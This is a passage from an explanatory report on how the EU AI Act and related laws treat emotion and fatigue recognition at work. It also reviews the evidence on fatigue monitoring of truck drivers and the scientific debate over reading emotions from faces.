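- The employer's own "needs" do not settle whether it is necessary. The test is objective, and it includes asking whether a less intrusive method would work.
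- The employer needs safeguards, such as a written expert opinion obtained in advance.
- The employer may not use the data for anything else, including assessing performance.

A chemical plant could thus measure workers' concentration while they handled a dangerous substance, but it would have to stop when they went back to paperwork, and supervisors could not look up the readings before an appraisal. The Commission also warns that continuous monitoring through wearables may itself add to stress at work, which is a good reason to ask whether a stress monitor is worth having.

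The conditions attached to the safety exception apply to detecting stress but not fatigue, because fatigue falls outside the ban and an employer needs no exception to detect it. Under Article 5(1)(f), a plant that measures stress beside a dangerous machine must show a specific danger and keep the data out of appraisals. A delivery firm that measures drowsiness has neither duty, although its purpose is just as much about safety and its data are just as useful for appraisals.

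Other law fills some of this gap. The GDPR limits secondary use of the drowsiness data, and the deletion duty covers the van's built-in systems. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses also has a separate heading for systems that manage work relationships, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A fatigue camera could fall under that heading if the firm used its results to allocate shifts or discipline drivers.

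### The allowance for staff training

*The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on labour law, notes that Article 5(1)(f) has two exceptions. The European Commission's guidelines effectively add a third. The Commission would let a call centre use emotion recognition on its own staff for personal training, provided that human resources staff do not see the results, the results do not affect the trainee's assessment or promotion, and the system has no impact on the work relationship. It would also allow emotion recognition in educational role-play, such as the training of actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect marks or certificates.

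The argument for the allowance is that keeping the results from the employer removes much of the harm that comes from unequal power. An employee who practises difficult calls with a machine then has little to fear from the employer and might even want the feedback.

But the Article contains no such exception, and the Commission itself says the exceptions must be read narrowly to protect fundamental rights. The allowance also does not address the scientific objection. If the software misreads a regional accent as hostile, the trainee will learn to speak in a way that suits the software rather than the caller.

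The conditions are also difficult to meet and to check. A team leader who sits beside the trainee may be outside the human resources department but may well have a say in promotions. Read strictly, the requirement of no impact on the work relationship is almost impossible to meet, because effective training makes people better at their jobs, and employers promote them for it. The Commission presumably means that the emotion scores themselves must have no effect. That rule is more sensible, but checking it still depends on the employer's word. An employer who relies on the allowance takes a legal risk, since a court would start from the Article, not the guidelines.

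EU countries can also close this gap themselves, because the Act lets them keep or introduce laws that protect workers better. Collective agreements may do the same. The Commission gives the example of a national law that bans emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Outside work and school

In shops, homes and private cars, emotion recognition is legal, but EU law classes it as high-risk, so systems must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

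The Regulation did not postpone the duty in Article 50(3) of the AI Act to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them. That duty is one of the transparency rules, which the law firm Steptoe says generally apply from 2 August 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Enforcement of the ban, including fines |
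| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

The AI Act requires shops to tell customers that cameras are reading their moods 16 months before it requires those readings to be accurate. The Act exempts systems from these high-risk requirements if they were on the market before the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. One unit on the market is enough to exempt the whole model, so a company that sold one mood-reading watch in November 2027 could go on selling the same model for years without meeting the requirements. Even exempt systems must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. The ban on inferring emotions at work has no such exemption for older systems.

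The European Commission uses a watch of this kind as an example in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published for comment in May 2026. The watch measures the wearer's voice and heart rate, estimates whether the wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored, and suggests ways to feel better. The Commission considers it high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. The maker probably cannot rely on Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a watch that tracks one person's moods almost certainly does.

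The classification thus does not depend on who receives the result. A watch that tells only its wearer "you seem sad" is high-risk. An advertiser who learns that a private motorist is tired and picks that moment to make an offer is not using emotion recognition, because tiredness is not an emotion. The high-risk requirements and the duty to inform that come with emotion recognition would therefore not apply, though they would if the advertiser chose a moment when the motorist was sad. The motorist would have to rely on the GDPR and on the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation, which cover only serious cases.

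### AI built into vehicles

In its draft, the Commission says a driver drowsiness system is not high-risk because fatigue is not an emotion. This example appears under the heading on emotion recognition, so it does not rule out the system being high-risk on other grounds, such as Article 6(1), which covers safety components of certain regulated products.

A drowsiness warning fits that description quite well. The 2026 Regulation defines a safety component to include any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Vehicles also need type approval, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes as approval by an authority before sale. *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act*, a guide from Modulos, which sells compliance software, accordingly puts the compulsory driver monitoring in the high-risk category, with duties from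 2 August 2028.

Modulos seems right about the category, but most of the duties do not apply directly to carmakers. Vehicles belong to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists products that already have their own approval systems. For high-risk AI in these products, the amended Article 2(2) directly applies only a few provisions, mainly the classification rule, a new Article on real-world testing and a group of Articles that amend other laws. The European Parliament and Council expect equivalent requirements to be added to the vehicle rules "in due course".

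Article 109 is one of the provisions meant to bring this about. Under its text, as given on DATUREX's *Art. 109 AI Act* page, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain technical rules for vehicles. Article 109 adds this obligation to Article 11 of the 2019 vehicle safety Regulation, which concerns automated vehicles, so it would affect the rules on driver availability monitoring more directly than those on drowsiness and distraction warnings, which come under Article 6.

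The 2026 Regulation moved machinery into Section B as well. A drowsiness detector built into an excavator will therefore follow machinery law, which the Commission must update with matching AI requirements that apply by August 2028. A wearable clipped to the driver's helmet might not be part of the machine, in which case the AI Act would apply to it directly if it fell into a high-risk category.

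Article 2(2) lists the provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in vehicles, and the ban in Article 5 is not among them. On a literal reading, a system that detected rage in order to limit the van's speed would be a safety component and would be exempt from both the ban and the conditions that the Commission attaches to the safety exception. A court might well reject that reading, since the Act treats the practices in Article 5 as the most harmful.

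Under the amended Act, AI used solely for convenience is not a safety component, so the whole Act applies to a feature that guesses the driver's mood to choose music. In a family car, the feature is high-risk and the driver must be told about it. In the delivery van, it appears to be illegal, because the van is a workplace and choosing music is neither a medical nor a safety reason. A carmaker that sells the same model to families and delivery firms would need a way to remove the feature from the vehicles it sells to the firms.

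### Platform workers

If the van's driver took deliveries through an app, the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, would also apply. It protects people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the European Commission lists it among the rules that apply alongside the AI Act.

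Article 7 of the Directive forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". This is stricter than the AI Act in two ways. It covers all personal data, not only biometric data, so a platform may not scan a courier's messages for signs of anger. The Commission's reading of the AI Act would allow an ordinary employer to do this. Article 7 also has no exception for safety, so a platform could not cite a specific danger to justify measuring a courier's stress.

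The Directive does not settle whether fatigue is a psychological state. A platform could point to Recital 18 of the AI Act, which calls fatigue physical, and argue that two EU laws adopted in the same year should use the same categories. A courier could reply that the Directive does not adopt the AI Act's definition, and that "psychological state" is broader than "emotion". Sleepiness is partly a feeling, which is why researchers measure it by asking people how sleepy they are. The Directive also prohibits platforms from inferring a worker's state of health, and a record of repeated drowsiness could suggest a sleep disorder.

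The platform's argument seems somewhat stronger for a simple warning, because a law meant to improve working conditions would be a strange reason to stop a platform from waking a courier who is falling asleep at the wheel. The argument is much weaker for a stored history of drowsy spells, which reveals more about the courier than a single warning. A platform could avoid the problem by limiting working hours instead, since a count of hours reveals nothing about the courier's mind. The van's built-in drowsiness warning should be lawful either way, because the platform does not run it and never receives the result.

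## How is fatigue monitored at work, and does it prevent accidents?

The drowsiness warning that EU law requires in the delivery van alerts only the driver. Fatigue monitoring at work usually also sends the result to someone who can tell the driver to stop. Suppliers advertise this feature, and the best-known study suggests that a call from the company reduces drowsy spells. The evidence that it reduces crashes is much weaker.

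### Cameras, headbands and rosters

Haulage firms mostly monitor fatigue with cab cameras that track the driver's eyelids. The US National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) singled out PERCLOS as an eye measure that had consistently shown promise, but cautioned that technology is no substitute for sleep. Many fleets held back for years because drivers disliked the cameras, but that reluctance is fading. Lockridge's *Dual-Facing Dashcams Gain Traction in 2025 Safety Survey* (2025) reports that cameras filming both the road and the cab are now among the fastest-growing safety technologies in American fleets. Work Truck's *Lytx Fatigue Detection Technology Surges in Fleet Adoption, Achieves 90% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the supplier Lytx launched a fatigue detector in July 2025 and had it in more than 23,000 vehicles within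 weeks.

Mines also use cab cameras, but some of their drivers wear a brain-wave headband instead. SmartCap, an Australian product, puts EEG electrodes in a band that fits inside a cap or hard hat, and software estimates from the brain waves how close the wearer is to falling asleep. The band works even if the wearer has dark glasses on, and workers can take it from one machine to the next, but they have to wear it against the skin for a whole shift.

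Airlines rely more on prediction. Before a crew flies, planners can run the roster through a mathematical model that estimates how tired the crew will be at each hour. Many of these models descend from the two-process model, which the Swiss sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. It combines a body clock, which makes people sleepiest in the early morning, with a sleep pressure that builds up while they are awake and drains away while they sleep. In a simple version, the pressure P left after t hours of sleep is

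P(t) = P(0) × e^(−t/4)

where P(0) is the pressure at bedtime and 4 is a typical time constant in hours. Eight hours of sleep leave about 14% of the pressure and five hours leave about 29%, so the short sleeper starts the day with twice as much.

A roster shows when a pilot could have slept, but not whether the pilot did. A model that scores fatigue from the roster therefore gives a pilot who was up all night with a crying baby the same score as a colleague with the same roster who slept well. A motion sensor on the wrist can record actual sleep times, but it means the employer is monitoring people while they sleep.

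Fatigue predictions based on real sleep data bear some relation to how people drive. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of research on pilots, truckers and astronauts, describes a study in which Mollicone and colleagues fed sensor data from 106 American truck drivers into a fatigue model and compared its output with hard braking. Mollicone runs a company that sells such models. The half of the driving time with higher predicted fatigue contained 58% of the hard braking, a rate about 40% higher than in the other half. The link is real but loose, since the other 42% happened when predicted fatigue was relatively low.

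### From the alarm to the file

*Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) is a promotional paper from Seeing Machines, an Australian maker of driver cameras. It describes a 24-hour monitoring centre that notifies managers of fatigue events so that they can act at once. The paper's evidence comes from a 2017 study by Michael Fitzharris of Monash University and three colleagues, which describes the process in enough detail to follow a single alert.

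One fatigue monitoring system for lorries uses a dashboard camera that takes 60 images of the driver's face per second, using infrared light that works in the dark and through most sunglasses. Software trained on more than 500 drowsy drivers tracks the driver's eyelids, pupils and head position. It records a fatigue event when the eyes stay closed for 1.5 seconds, during which a lorry at 90 km/h travels about 38 metres. A voice then announces "fatigue detected" or a tone sounds, and the seat vibrates in pulses for four seconds.

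The alarm is designed to go off before anyone checks it, because a driver whose head has dropped needs a jolt whether they are dozing or looking at a phone.

The system also uploads the event to the supplier's operations centre, where a trained analyst watches a three-second video clip and checks the lorry's recent speed, acceleration and position. The analyst discards false positives, and the centre notifies the haulage company's dispatchers of real events. A dispatcher then talks to the driver and may recommend a break or send another driver to take over.

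The event then stays on file, and the company can watch the footage. A manager may use the record to change the roster or to coach or discipline the driver. Insurers and courts may also want it.

The dispatcher is probably the weakest part of the system, because the person who decides whether the lorry stops may also have promised a customer delivery by six in the morning. Some in the trade admit that sales pitches are often vague about what should happen after a detection. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Catching Driver Fatigue is One Thing* (2026), an article that Lytx sponsored, concedes that few fleets have worked this out.

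Some suppliers want software to fill the gap. *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a camera platform whose AI agents follow up on what the camera records. They would respond faster than a busy dispatcher and be less influenced by delivery times. But they could also replace the only person to whom a driver can explain why they haven't stopped, for example because the next lay-by is 40 km away.

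### Fewer drowsy spells, but fewer crashes?

Fitzharris and colleagues analysed data from one Australian freight company between 2011 and 2015. Its 342 camera-equipped trucks covered almost 80 million kilometres. The company introduced the system in stages, which let the researchers compare three periods:

| Period | Who learned of a fatigue event | Trips with at least one event | Events per hour driven, compared with the silent period |
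|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nobody at the time | 3.74% | – |
| Alarm only | The driver | 1.3% | 66% fewer |
| Alarm and call | The driver and the company | 0.18% | 94% fewer |

The call removed about five-sixths of the drowsy spells that remained with the alarm alone. This is the strongest evidence for sending the monitoring result outside the cab, and it gives the van's owner a serious argument for doing so.

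Seeing Machines paid for the study and supplied the data, and one of the four authors, Michael Lenné, had become a senior scientist there in 2014. The drop is much too large to be chance, and it also appeared in the 16 trucks that ran in all three periods. But the study had no control group, and the trucking company had started to give drivers information on fatigue and health in 2011. The researchers also never learned what the dispatchers did after an alert. Drivers may have rested more, or they may have tried harder to keep their eyes open to avoid a call. Some sunglasses block the infrared light, and the system discards images in which it cannot track the eyelids, so a driver could easily have avoided calls by wearing such sunglasses. Nothing suggests that drivers did this, but the published figures could not rule it out.

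The study did not measure crashes or near-crashes. It relies on the well-established link between sleepiness and crashes, so a benefit is likely, but the study does not show how large that benefit is.

Independent researchers, including several at the US government's occupational safety institute, have found a similar pattern for other kinds of risky driving. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) compared warning lights in the cab with coaching by supervisors who used video of the driver. Lights alone did no better than no feedback, but lights combined with coaching clearly reduced risky driving. The company's involvement seems to matter, although this study also counted risky behaviour rather than crashes.

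An older American trial came closer to measuring safety. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009), funded by the US Department of Transportation, examined 102 drivers from three trucking fleets over 2.4 million miles. Some drivers received warnings from a PERCLOS camera, and a control group did not. The warned drivers were less drowsy, but they slept no more and no better than before. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in safety-critical events, meaning crashes, near-crashes and similar conflicts.

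Warnings could still be useful. The device was an early prototype that gave many false alerts and sometimes counted a glance at the mirrors as closed eyes, and 102 drivers are too few to reveal a modest effect on rare events. But the result does show that measured drowsiness can fall without a measurable fall in danger. This may be partly because drivers often responded to an alert by making a phone call or rolling down a window, when the designers had wanted them to stop driving.

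Newer research is mostly larger, but it has not closed the gap:

- Automotive World's *Smart Eye and Greater Than reveal the extent to which ADDW alerts* presents data on fleet drivers from two companies that sell driver monitoring and risk scoring. Distraction alerts lowered crash risk by about 10% on average, but the risk was generally back to its earlier level after two minutes. The "risk" is a model's estimate.
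- The camera firm Samsara analysed 2,600 fleets and found large falls in harsh driving events, speeding and phone use, according to Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras*.
- Fitzharris led a new projection, which Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* describes. It starts from the share of serious crashes that involve distraction or drowsiness and estimates how many injuries the technology could prevent. It does not count injuries that the technology has prevented.

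FleetOwner's *ATRI launches study to assess safety benefits of driver-facing cameras* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's own research body, began asking fleets for safety figures from before and after they installed driver-facing cameras. The industry started this only after the cameras had become common.

It is hard to tell whether monitoring prevents accidents, partly because crash numbers vary so much by chance. A fleet that averages ten serious crashes a year will have between about four and sixteen in most years by chance alone, so the effect of a system that prevented a third of them could go unnoticed for years. Investigators also struggle to say which crashes involved fatigue. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How to Reduce Commercial Driver Fatigue* points out that there is no agreed definition of fatigue, no roadside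 test like the breathalyser and no reliable way to establish it afterwards.

Crash data exist for lane departure warnings, which track road markings rather than the driver's body. US DOT's *Trucks with Lane Departure Warning Technology Had 21 Percent Lower Crash Rate* (2024) summarises three years of data from 117 fleets. The comparison is observational, and trucks with the warning may have differed in other ways, such as being newer or having more careful owners. Still, the crash evidence for these warnings is better than for cameras that track the driver's eyelids, and the warnings don't give the employer information about how the driver slept.

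### What happened when America automated the logbook

Governments have mostly tackled tired driving by limiting drivers' hours. The United States has done this for interstate truckers since the 1930s. *‘Data Driven’ Review* recounts how, for almost as long, truckers, their employers and their customers have found ways around the limits when money was at stake. Drivers kept paper logs, which were easy to falsify. In 2012 Congress told regulators to require an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. The resulting rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015), took effect in December 2017, and strict enforcement began in April 2018.

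The device monitors work rather than the worker's body, so it is a good test of whether less intrusive monitoring is enough. The Department of Transportation expected it to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the electronic logging device mandate using millions of roadside inspections and all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Drivers obeyed the hours limits more. In EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), the researchers reported that the worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. But crashes rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among firms with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Unsafe driving, such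 as speeding, also rose most among small and medium-sized firms that had not used the devices before.

Scott told FreightWaves, in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, that the mandate had cut drivers' productive time, so they had to work faster. Drivers could no longer cheat on their hours, so some sped to make up the miles. The researchers call this offence displacement, a term from criminology, because monitoring one kind of misconduct pushed people towards another.

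*Whoops ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents Unsafe Driving Behavior Says Report*, from The Truckers Report, reports that American truck crashes averaged 1,717 a week before the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate, 1,912 during the first months of light enforcement, and 1,703 after strict enforcement began. The light enforcement period fell in winter, when roads are worse. The official forecast was only about 35 fewer crashes a week, or 2%, which would have been too small to detect in such noisy totals even if it had come true.

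The comparison between large and small firms is more convincing than the totals, because weather and traffic should affect both alike, while the mandate changed little for large carriers, most of which already had logging devices. However, the study covers only about half a year of strict enforcement, and drivers and shippers may have adapted since. It also does not show that the hours limits themselves are useless. The US government cannot confirm that the mandate has improved safety, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

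The same thing could happen with fatigue cameras. A driver who is paid by distance and loses 20 minutes to a compulsory break has the same reason to speed afterwards. A study that counted only fatigue events would record that trip as a success.

### What monitoring does to drivers

Drivers' views of monitoring depend heavily on who does it. Casey, Miles-Johnson and Stevens (2025) interviewed 36 Australian truck drivers and eight transport managers for *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*. Thirty-three of the 44 thought that company systems, which included eye monitors, satellite tracking and electronic work diaries, could help with rest and compliance. Nobody raised privacy concerns about these systems. One driver liked that the data could "hold the company to account" if a manager pushed staff to break the rules.

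The same interviewees were much less happy with the roadside cameras that enforcement agencies use to calculate whether a truck has stopped for long enough, and twenty-three of them objected. Some said that tired drivers keep driving until they pass a camera before taking their long break, because stopping before the camera can make the records look like an offence.

Casey and colleagues recruited drivers through employers, a union and other representative bodies, and some volunteered after hearing a podcast. This may have favoured people from better-run firms, and eight interviewees said that live monitoring is largely confined to bigger companies. The absence of privacy complaints therefore doesn't show that drivers in general are content. Resistance has led American fleets to delay buying cameras, and lawyers now warn them about claims under state biometric, wiretap and notice laws, as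 Scirica (2026) explains in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*.

The fear that comes up most is that employers will use monitoring to discipline drivers. For the report by Blanco and colleagues, researchers also telephoned trucking managers who had not used the device. These managers worried that drivers would see a drowsiness camera as a basis for punishment or dismissal, but thought drivers would accept it more readily if the company explained how it would use the data and did not use them to punish anyone. In Australia, Casey and colleagues heard a similar concern from a manager, who said that he could deal with a driver's problems if the driver rang in, but that drivers who feared for their jobs would come to work tired and put everyone at risk. A camera that makes drivers afraid to admit tiredness could therefore deprive an employer of its easiest source of information, the drivers' own reports.

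Research on electronic monitoring in other workplaces is divided, with some studies finding lower morale, less job satisfaction and more stress. Monitoring can also penalise good driving, because braking hard to avoid a child counts as a harsh event, just as braking hard after not paying attention does. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, told regulators that monitoring can count defensive manoeuvres against drivers and can be distracting, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

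How managers use the data seems to matter at least as much as the device. In Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, researchers who interviewed 25 managers found that the same technology could improve safety or undermine it. Some drivers resisted systems they found intrusive or out of touch with real roads, while others trusted the automation too much and paid less attention. Clear, constructive coaching helped. Similarly, Teletrac Navman's research on commercial drivers, described by Lockridge (2026) in *Driver Trust Can Make or Break the Success of Fleet Safety Technology*, found that openness about data and positive feedback shaped how drivers responded. Teletrac Navman sells the cameras, so it has an interest in finding that resistance calls for better management rather than fewer cameras, but the finding fits what the drivers in the Australian interviews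 said.

### Is the schedule to blame?

The main objection to fatigue monitoring is that drivers are tired because of how companies schedule and pay them. A camera detects the tired driver but doesn't change the schedule, so responsibility moves from the company that planned the night run to the driver who nodded off during it.

Much of the evidence suggests that pay and schedules contribute to truck drivers' fatigue. Two-thirds of the drivers whom Casey and colleagues interviewed were paid by the kilometre, the trip or a similar measure, so they earned nothing during a two-hour wait at a loading dock and lost money when they took a rest break. "If the truck's not moving, you're not earning money", one of them said. An American survey of about 500 truckers, summarised in *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1*, linked long waits to load with both tiredness and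 close calls. *Factors Associated with Fatigued Driving among Australian Truck Drivers*, which drew on one of Australia's largest surveys of the trade, concluded that changing only drivers' lifestyles and personal attributes was unlikely to make a significant difference, and called for a review of rosters.

The sociologist Karen Levy argues in *Data Driven*, a book based on years of research among American truckers, that the electronic logging mandate enforces the hours limits without changing the per-mile pay that gives drivers a reason to break them. The logs also give managers data on the truck that goes well beyond what the law was meant to check. Enforcement, too, tends to fall on drivers rather than managers. Six of the eight managers in the Australian interviews said that inspectors rarely pursued them, although the law there also makes managers and schedulers responsible.

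The usual objection to relying on hours limits is that they miss people who sleep badly. A driver can spend ten hours off duty looking after a sick child, and those hours will still be recorded as legal rest. In the Australian study, 28 of the 44 interviewees said that family worries affected how drivers coped with fatigue even before they left home. The driver whose words gave the study its title knew he was unfit to drive and drove anyway. A better schedule would not have helped him, but a camera might have.

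Both sides can cite a crash near Highland, Illinois. At 1:48 a.m. on 12 July 2023, a Greyhound coach left Interstate 70 and hit three lorries parked on the exit ramp of a rest area, killing three passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Motorcoach with Combination Vehicles Parked Along Exit Ramp* (2025) attributes the crash to the driver's fatigue.

The driver's hours were almost entirely legal. The NTSB found one breach in the logs, 49 minutes of extra driving four days earlier, which the driver had put down to a traffic delay. But the schedule could put him on duty at any time of day or night, and he had been awake for at least 16 hours. He also had sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and limits on driving hours would not have revealed how often he used his treatment device. It had recorded at least four hours' use on only 64%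 of nights in the previous two weeks, below the 70% that Greyhound's policy required before a driver could renew a medical certificate.

The coach also had a camera system, which recorded 71 events in the year before the crash, mostly for following too closely, not stopping fully and speeding. Two months before the crash, the driver had one of the 20 highest violation scores among 1,054 drivers. Greyhound had no written policy for using this information, and it had not set the system up to detect fatigue or give real-time alerts for it. Several passengers told investigators that the coach had repeatedly drifted out of its lane, and one woke four or five times as the wheels ran over the rumble strips.

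The NTSB addressed both explanations. It recommended that Greyhound make its schedules less irregular and use the monitoring data to detect fatigue and discipline drivers, up to dismissal. It also repeated an earlier call for rules on drivers' hours that account for the early-morning low in alertness. The recommendations on schedules and hours seem well founded. Dismissal is harder to defend for drowsiness than for speeding, because the investigators traced this driver's tiredness partly to the company's schedules. Drivers who expect to lose their jobs over drowsiness also have a strong reason to hide it.

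The reply about bad sleepers is sound, but it justifies less than suppliers claim. It supports an alarm, and it may support a call that gets the driver off the road, but it doesn't explain why a manager needs a history of each driver's drowsy spells. The stronger case for keeping records is that they can expose a bad schedule, and the company that Fitzharris and colleagues studied did use its data to plan crews and rosters. For that purpose, the van's owner could count drowsy spells by route instead of by driver. If several drivers nod off on the Thursday late run, the owner needs to change the run and can do so without knowing their names. In a firm with only two drivers, though, the names would be easy to guess.

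## Is tiredness a different kind of state from an emotion?

The delivery firm may aim its cab camera at drowsiness but not at anger, because Recital 18 of the AI Act counts fatigue as a physical state. Lawmakers gave no argument for this in the recital, so anyone who wants to test the line has to supply one. The most plausible has three premises:

1. Fatigue is a state of the body, and an emotion is a state of mind.
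2. Software can read a bodily state from the body, but it can only guess at a state of mind.
3. Reading someone's body intrudes on them less than reading their mind.

If all of these premises were true, it would make sense to ban inferring emotions at work and exempt fatigue. Each premise has some merit, but not enough to justify the recital's distinction.

### Tiredness is also a feeling

Tiredness clearly has bodily causes. Hours awake and the time of day bring it on, so an airline can roughly predict it from a roster, which nobody could do with anger. But tiredness is also a feeling, and some psychologists who map feelings put it on the same map as joy and fear.

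The best-known of these maps is the circumplex, a circle with two axes. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) ran one axis from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to arousal. Excitement falls between pleasure and arousal, and depression falls opposite, between displeasure and sleepiness. To test the model, Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 words, including "angry", "glad" and "tired", into eight categories and then arrange the categories in a circle. Thirty-four put "tired" under sleepiness. Ten arranged the circle exactly as Russell had predicted, and the average of all 36 arrangements also matched the prediction.

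Russell included sleepiness among his eight categories from the start, but this doesn't prove that it is an emotion. He told the students that the words described "moods, feelings, temporary states, affect, or emotions", so sleepiness could have been included as just a temporary state. *Positive Emotions*, a university textbook chapter, explains that Watson and Tellegen (1985) used a stricter definition, counting a positive state as a true emotion only if it was both pleasant and highly arousing. That excludes calm, and the same reasoning would presumably exclude tiredness. Another model splits arousal into two scales. One runs from energy to tiredness and follows the daily clock, while the other runs from tension to calm and probably underlies anxiety and stress. This separation of fatigue from anxiety is the best support that the recital gets from psychology, although both scales still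 describe feelings.

The recital's other example, pain, is harder to defend. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has defined pain since 1979 as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to tissue damage, and a note to the original definition called it "always a psychological state". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) reports that a 14-member task force reconsidered the definition for nearly two years and changed how it describes the link to tissue damage, but kept the word "emotional". *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain*, on the World Health Organization's classifications, notes that people in pain generally do not separate its emotional and sensory parts.

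EU vehicle law treats drowsiness partly as a feeling. By default, manufacturers test their drowsiness warnings against drivers' own reports of sleepiness, and the threshold is the point where drivers say they need some effort to stay awake.

A defender of the recital could fairly reply that "physical" only means "having a bodily cause", and that laws often use words more loosely than scientists do. But a state with a bodily cause is not necessarily easy to detect or harmless to reveal, so the argument depends mostly on the other two premises.

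### What a face reveals about emotions

Much of the case against reading emotions from faces goes back to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019). They examined what they call the common view, that people scowl when angry, pout when sad, and so on, reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face. The three shortcomings they name reappear almost word for word in Recital 44 of the AI Act.

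An analysis that pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people in an emotional episode showed the expected facial expression 22% of the time on average, and between 11% and 35% depending on the emotion. A camera that relied on these expressions to detect emotions would therefore miss nearly four in five episodes, even if it read every face perfectly. For most emotions, the expected expression still appeared more often than chance, so faces do provide some information.

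Researchers know less about specificity, the extent to which a scowl indicates only anger, because most studies did not measure how often the expression appeared without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues mention that people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. People can also produce the smile that supposedly shows real happiness when they are not happy.

Other bodily signals are no more reliable. In anger, the skin's electrical conductance can go up, go down or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. The review concludes that no objective measure, or pattern of measures, reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. Testing whether a scowl shows anger is therefore circular, because researchers must already know who is angry, and usually they can only ask the participants or assume that the situation made them angry.

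Defenders of basic emotions reply that the review criticizes a cruder theory than theirs. They say each emotion has a typical face, and that real faces vary around it because people hide what they feel, follow local manners or grow up with regional differences in expression, somewhat like accents. Keltner and Cordaro, whom the review quotes, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotions. This answers the charge of naivety, but it doesn't help an employer much, because a camera meant to detect irritation in drivers also has to detect it in those who hide it.

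A more substantial reply, from newer work, is that researchers looked at too few emotions and too few faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan. Using a neural network, researchers found at least 12 dimensions of facial expression that varied with what people said they felt. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, 21 of 28 dimensions of expression had very similar meanings across cultures. Alan Cowen, who worked on both studies, founded Hume AI, a company that has sold software for measuring emotional expression.

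Critics argue that the number of emotions researchers find depends on their method. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* takes as a case study an earlier project by Cowen and Keltner, who started with 34 emotion labels, collected 2,185 short videos to evoke them, and asked viewers which labels fitted how they felt. Barrett and others have suggested that the project's statistical technique favours finding the categories the researchers started with. Two studies Barrett worked on found much less regularity. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found even moderately consistent facial expressions for only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise). *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people in a Tanzanian foraging community read faces in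 the supposedly universal way.

The scientific dispute is still open, but the employer has the narrower question of whether the weekly mood score is right about a particular driver. The large video study found massive differences between individuals, so patterns averaged over thousands of people can be real and still reveal little about one driver on a given day.

Better software won't settle this either. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs tried to label facial movements in everyday photographs, and their accuracy fell below 83%, compared with more than 90% in ideal laboratory conditions. Programs have surely improved since, but even a perfect record of movements such as a lowered brow would not show what the driver felt.

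### What the body reveals about sleep

Sleep is easier to recognise than anger. As a person dozes off, the brain's alpha waves give way to slower ones of roughly 4 to 7 cycles a second, the eyes start to roll slowly and the muscles slacken. Sleep laboratories score recordings in 30-second stretches by fixed rules. Human scorers agree least about the lightest stage of sleep, which matters most for driving, but they share a definition of it. Some workplace devices already use these signals. Wolters Kluwer cites a case study by the EU's workplace safety agency on a headband that detects microsleeps, lapses of a few seconds, from brain waves and alerts the wearer immediately.

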